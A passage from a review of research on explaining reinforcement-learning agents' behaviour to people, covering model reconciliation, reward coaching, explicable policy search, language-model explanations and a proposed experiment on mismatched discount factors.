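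The 82 participants in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018) also preferred fuller explanations. They compared explanations of an agent's behaviour in pairs and favoured those that covered the agent's whole strategy and gave plenty of information. The task was simple enough that the best single action was usually obvious, which may have made explanations of one action seem pointless.

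In the second rescue study, 27 people played the commander and judged whether each of 12 routes was the best possible or merely workable. A correct answer earned 50 points and a wrong one lost 20. Participants could give up 5 points to get an explanation, which might be a full list of differences, a minimally complete explanation, or a partial one that guaranteed only that the route was workable. Those who asked for an explanation judged the route correctly in the great majority of cases, even when the explanation was partial. Most participants found the explanations helpful and easy to understand, and a majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown.

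This is encouraging, but there was no comparison group without explanations, so it is unclear how many of the same people would have been right anyway. The requests also fit the theory poorly. About a third of the time, people asked for an explanation of a route that was already optimal on their own map. This is understandable because a wrong answer scored 70 points less than a right one, so asking was worthwhile if it raised the chance of being right by more than about 7 percentage points.

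The opposite mistake, not asking about a route that was suboptimal on their own map, matters more. People made it about 40% of the time. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this mainly to people's limited ability to work out the consequences of what they know. Many apparently couldn't find the best plan in their own model, even with a map in front of them.

### Misunderstandings about rewards

Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes, in *Explanation-based Reward Coaching to Improve Human Performance via Reinforcement Learning* (2019), describe a robot that coaches its human partner. They assume that a person who makes poor choices is planning sensibly but doesn't know about some of the rewards. The robot has the full set of rewards, computes a policy for each subset, and checks which policy best fits what the person is doing. In a grid with a reward of 10 in one corner and 100 in another, a person heading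 for the 10 probably doesn't know about the 100. The robot then finds the missing reward that would help the person most to learn about, and mentions it if the benefit outweighs the interruption.

With n rewards there are 2ⁿ subsets to consider, so the method soon becomes impractical. It also can't detect a reward that the person only imagines, or impatience. Someone who knows about both rewards but has a low discount factor may still head for the 10 if it is closer.

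In a test of the method, 26 people from a university filled in a 6 × 6 colour version of Sudoku together with a robot arm. No row could repeat a colour, and no two neighbouring blocks could match, even diagonally. If someone picked a block that would make the puzzle impossible to finish, the robot warned them before they put it down. It gave some people only the warning, and told others which rule the move would eventually break as well. A third group made no such mistakes and heard nothing.

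| Outcome | Warning only | Warning with reason |
|---|---|---|
| Games that ended in failure | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

A difference this large would be unlikely by chance (p ≈ 0.02 by Fisher's exact test), though the researchers hadn't expected it when they designed the study. People who ignored the bare warnings wrote that they didn't trust the robot because it gave no reasons. People who heard reasons gave the robot higher ratings for helpfulness than those who heard warnings alone (p < 0.009), but their ratings of its intelligence were not significantly higher. Ratings of its sociability did not differ significantly across the three conditions.

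It's less clear that the explanations corrected anyone's rewards. The participants had learned both rules beforehand and solved practice puzzles to show they understood them. Their mistakes may have come from failing to look far enough ahead, in which case the robot was spelling out a consequence of rules they already knew, which is useful but different from model reconciliation.

Kraske, Saksena and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation through Reward Model Reconciliation using POMDP Tree Search*, try to diagnose a difference in rewards from a single disagreement. Their user knows what the rewards depend on but may weight them differently from the planning algorithm. When the user proposes another action, the method looks for the weights w that are closest to the algorithm's weights v and make the user's action at least as good:

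minimise Σ |wᵢ − vᵢ| subject to Q_w(user's action) ≥ Q_w(algorithm's action),

with no weight below zero. The method works even when the planner can't observe the state directly and has to act on its beliefs about it.

In one example, two repair workers serve three buildings, all of which seem to have faults. The penalty for leaving a fault too long is 250 at the first building and 125 at each of the others. The algorithm sends both workers to the first building, and the user asks why one of them shouldn't go to the second. The method estimates that the user gives the first building's penalty a weight of 0.68, where the algorithm uses 1, and leaves the other weights almost unchanged. The system can then remind the user that faults at the first building carry a larger penalty.

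The method can give a wrong diagnosis at the fork. When a listener proposes going near, near is worth 4w₁ and far is worth 6.48w₂, and the smallest change that makes them equal is to lower w₂ to about 0.62. The robot would conclude that the listener values a far delivery at 6.2 instead of 10. This is false if the listener is Ada, who already values it at 10. Telling her that it is worth 10 changes nothing, and the robot never mentions the discount factor.

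Kraske and colleagues acknowledge that many weightings can explain one choice and that their estimate can be poor, especially when the user's weights are far from the algorithm's. They suggest several rounds of explanation and feedback. The repair problem is a worked example, and they had not yet tested the method with users.

### Working back from what the observer expected

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Model Transforms* presents a method that searches for the smallest change to the agent's MDP that would produce the behaviour the observer expects. The method doesn't assume which part of the model the observer has wrong. In the paper's main example, an observer expects a taxi to drive straight to its passenger, but the taxi goes somewhere else first. The taxi still makes the detour when the method lets it drive through walls, but it goes straight to the passenger when it no longer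 needs fuel, so the observer probably overlooked the fuel.

The search is slow because the agent must learn a policy for the changed MDP at each attempt. The researchers compared three versions of the search in 12 environments, including Taxi, Frozen Lake and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They simulated the observers by hiding some features of the environment from them. The exhaustive version reproduced the expected behaviour best but took up to nine times as long as the fastest version. The fastest version reused earlier learning and tested several changes at once, and it matched the expected action in at least 84% of the relevant states in the single-agent environments.

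A high match doesn't prove that the method has found the observer's mistake. At the fork, for example, it could settle on a lower success rate when the observer is wrong about the discount factor. The experiments couldn't have identified that mistake, because none of the five kinds of change altered the discount factor. They all simplified the states or the effects and requirements of actions. The experiments also had no human participants.

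### When the agent is unsure what the listener believes

Vasileiou and colleagues represent the listener's probable beliefs as weighted logical statements, where a higher weight means greater certainty. An explanation can include statements for the listener to accept and others to give up.

One of their examples, put in concrete terms, shows why both may be necessary. A robot wants to explain why it must inspect a box. It knows that the box is fragile and that fragile boxes need inspection. The listener thinks there's a 50% chance that the box needs inspecting, but is fairly sure that it came from a certain supplier and that this supplier never sends fragile goods. The robot's two facts would show that the box needs inspecting if the listener accepted them, but they conflict with the listener's beliefs, and their probability in the listener's model is only about 10%. If the robot also explains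 that the supplier sometimes sends fragile goods, and has sent some this time, that probability rises to 50%.

The tests measured how quickly a computer could find such explanations. The researchers took planning, scheduling and random logic problems, created the listeners' models by deleting 10% to 50% of the statements and shortening others, and allowed 500 seconds per problem. The new algorithm solved 28 of the 37 planning problems when the models differed least and 24 when they differed most, slightly more than an older algorithm that ignored the uncertainty (25 and 22). But on the random problems, the new algorithm solved 20 or 21 in each setting, while the older one solved between 23 and 29. Explanations generally grew longer as the models moved further apart.

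The experiments used randomly generated weights rather than weights based on people's beliefs. The results therefore show how much computation the explanations require, but not whether a person would find them convincing. The framework also uses logic rather than MDPs, so it would need further work to handle a disagreement about the discount factor γ.

### Meeting expectations instead of explaining

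An agent can also change its behaviour so that there is less to explain. Gong and Zhang, in *Explicable Policy Search* (2022), train an agent to maximise

expected return + λ × explicability.

Explicability is the negative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the distribution of the agent's paths from the distribution a person expects. Explicability is zero when the two distributions match and falls as they grow more different. The weight λ sets how much return the agent will give up to act as the person expects.

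The person's expectations depend on their beliefs about both transition probabilities and rewards. Gong and Zhang show people pairs of short clips, ask which is closer to what they expected, and fit a single substitute reward to the answers instead of learning the two sets of beliefs separately. The agent then learns from its own reward combined with the substitute, plus terms that favour randomness in its actions and surroundings.

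Simulations in four navigation tasks show the trade-off. In two of them, the simulated observer wrongly believed that the robot slipped on ice but coped well with sand. When the robot could easily get stuck in sand, it learned to take the icy route despite the observer's expectations. When sand merely slowed it down, it took the sandy route, and its return was 92.4, compared with 93.3 for a standard agent that ignored expectations. Gong and Zhang tuned λ by hand to get these results.

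Another experiment was a driving study in which the car in front brakes suddenly on a sleety road. Of the 14 people who supplied training data, 12 expected braking to work well, although the road was slippery. Eleven other people then rated three agents from 1 to 10.

| Agent | What it does | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Explicable policy search | Brakes, then changes lane | 7.6 |
| Agent trained only on expectations | Brakes and gets dangerously close | 5.9 |
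| Standard agent | Changes lane at once | 5.0 |

The ratings differed significantly overall (p = 0.037), but the test treated the 33 ratings as independent even though each person rated all three agents. With so few people, the agents' ranking is uncertain.

The agent's success also does not correct the misunderstanding. A passenger who thinks that brakes work well on sleet still thinks so after the ride, and may later drive as if they do. Similarly, a robot that takes the near route to please Ada teaches her nothing about the far route.

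Gong and Zhang assume that the person and the agent have the same discount factor, γ. If the two factors differed, their substitute reward might compensate for some of the difference, since changing the rewards can have the same effect as changing γ, but they didn't test this.

### Explanations by language models

Another way to deal with a listener whose beliefs are unknown is to have a language model infer them from the person's questions, which often reveal them. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model in a wheelchair-mounted robot arm for people with severe motor impairments. A user who asks why the arm can't pick up the greenish cup evidently thinks the robot has seen such a cup.

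The language model compares the question with the robot's records. It checks, in order, whether they include this kind of object, whether the action is possible, whether the robot has located the object, and whether an unmet condition blocks the action. The first mismatch becomes the explanation. The system doesn't need a full model of the user, only the part the question concerns.

The user can also contradict the robot. If the robot says it can't act because the microwave is closed, and the user replies that it's open, the robot updates its own model. This removes the usual assumption that the agent is right, at least about the current scene. Teaching the robot new objects or skills still takes an expert. Besch and colleagues implemented the system on a real robot and a digital copy of it. The system handles differences about objects and actions, and a question such as "Why can't you grasp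 the apple?" doesn't reveal the user's discount factor.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies. The explanations in the study gave reasons why an answer was correct, which weren't necessarily the reasons the model chose that answer.

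*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) measured understanding more directly. It asked 28 people to predict how GPT-4, a model from 2023, would answer follow-up questions, with and without the model's explanations of its earlier answers. The explanations raised average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but raised accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

Although neither study involved an MDP, and explaining an answer differs from explaining a policy, both are a reason to be careful with ratings of trust and helpfulness, including those from the Sudoku and rescue studies. A stricter test at the fork would be to explain the robot's choice to Ada, change the near reward to 6 or 7, and ask her what the robot will do. She should predict that it will choose far at 6 and near at 7.

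### The missing experiment on discount factors

A search of preprints up to December 2026 found no experiment that isolated a difference in discount factor between a person and the agent whose behaviour they were judging. The simulated listeners of Sreedharan and colleagues sometimes had a different discount factor, but often had other mistakes as well.

The nearest discussion is in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), which considers an algorithm that infers what people value from their choices between short stretches of behaviour. If the algorithm assumes the wrong discount factor, it will still look for rewards that fit the choices, but the optimal policy for those rewards may not be the one the people wanted. The paper offers a speculative suggestion that the algorithm should use the same discounting as the people, and notes that the question lacks a rigorous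 treatment. People may also discount hyperbolically, in which case no single γ would be right.

Nobody can observe a person's discount factor directly, but an experiment could create one. If a game has a 30% chance of ending after each step, a player who wants to win as much as possible should act as if γ were 0.7. But a player who misjudges that chance has a false belief about transition probabilities, so correcting it would test an explanation of those probabilities rather than the discount factor. Delaying real payments would bring in people's own patience, which researchers control less. In both designs, the researchers would have to check that participants agreed with the agent about every reward and probability.
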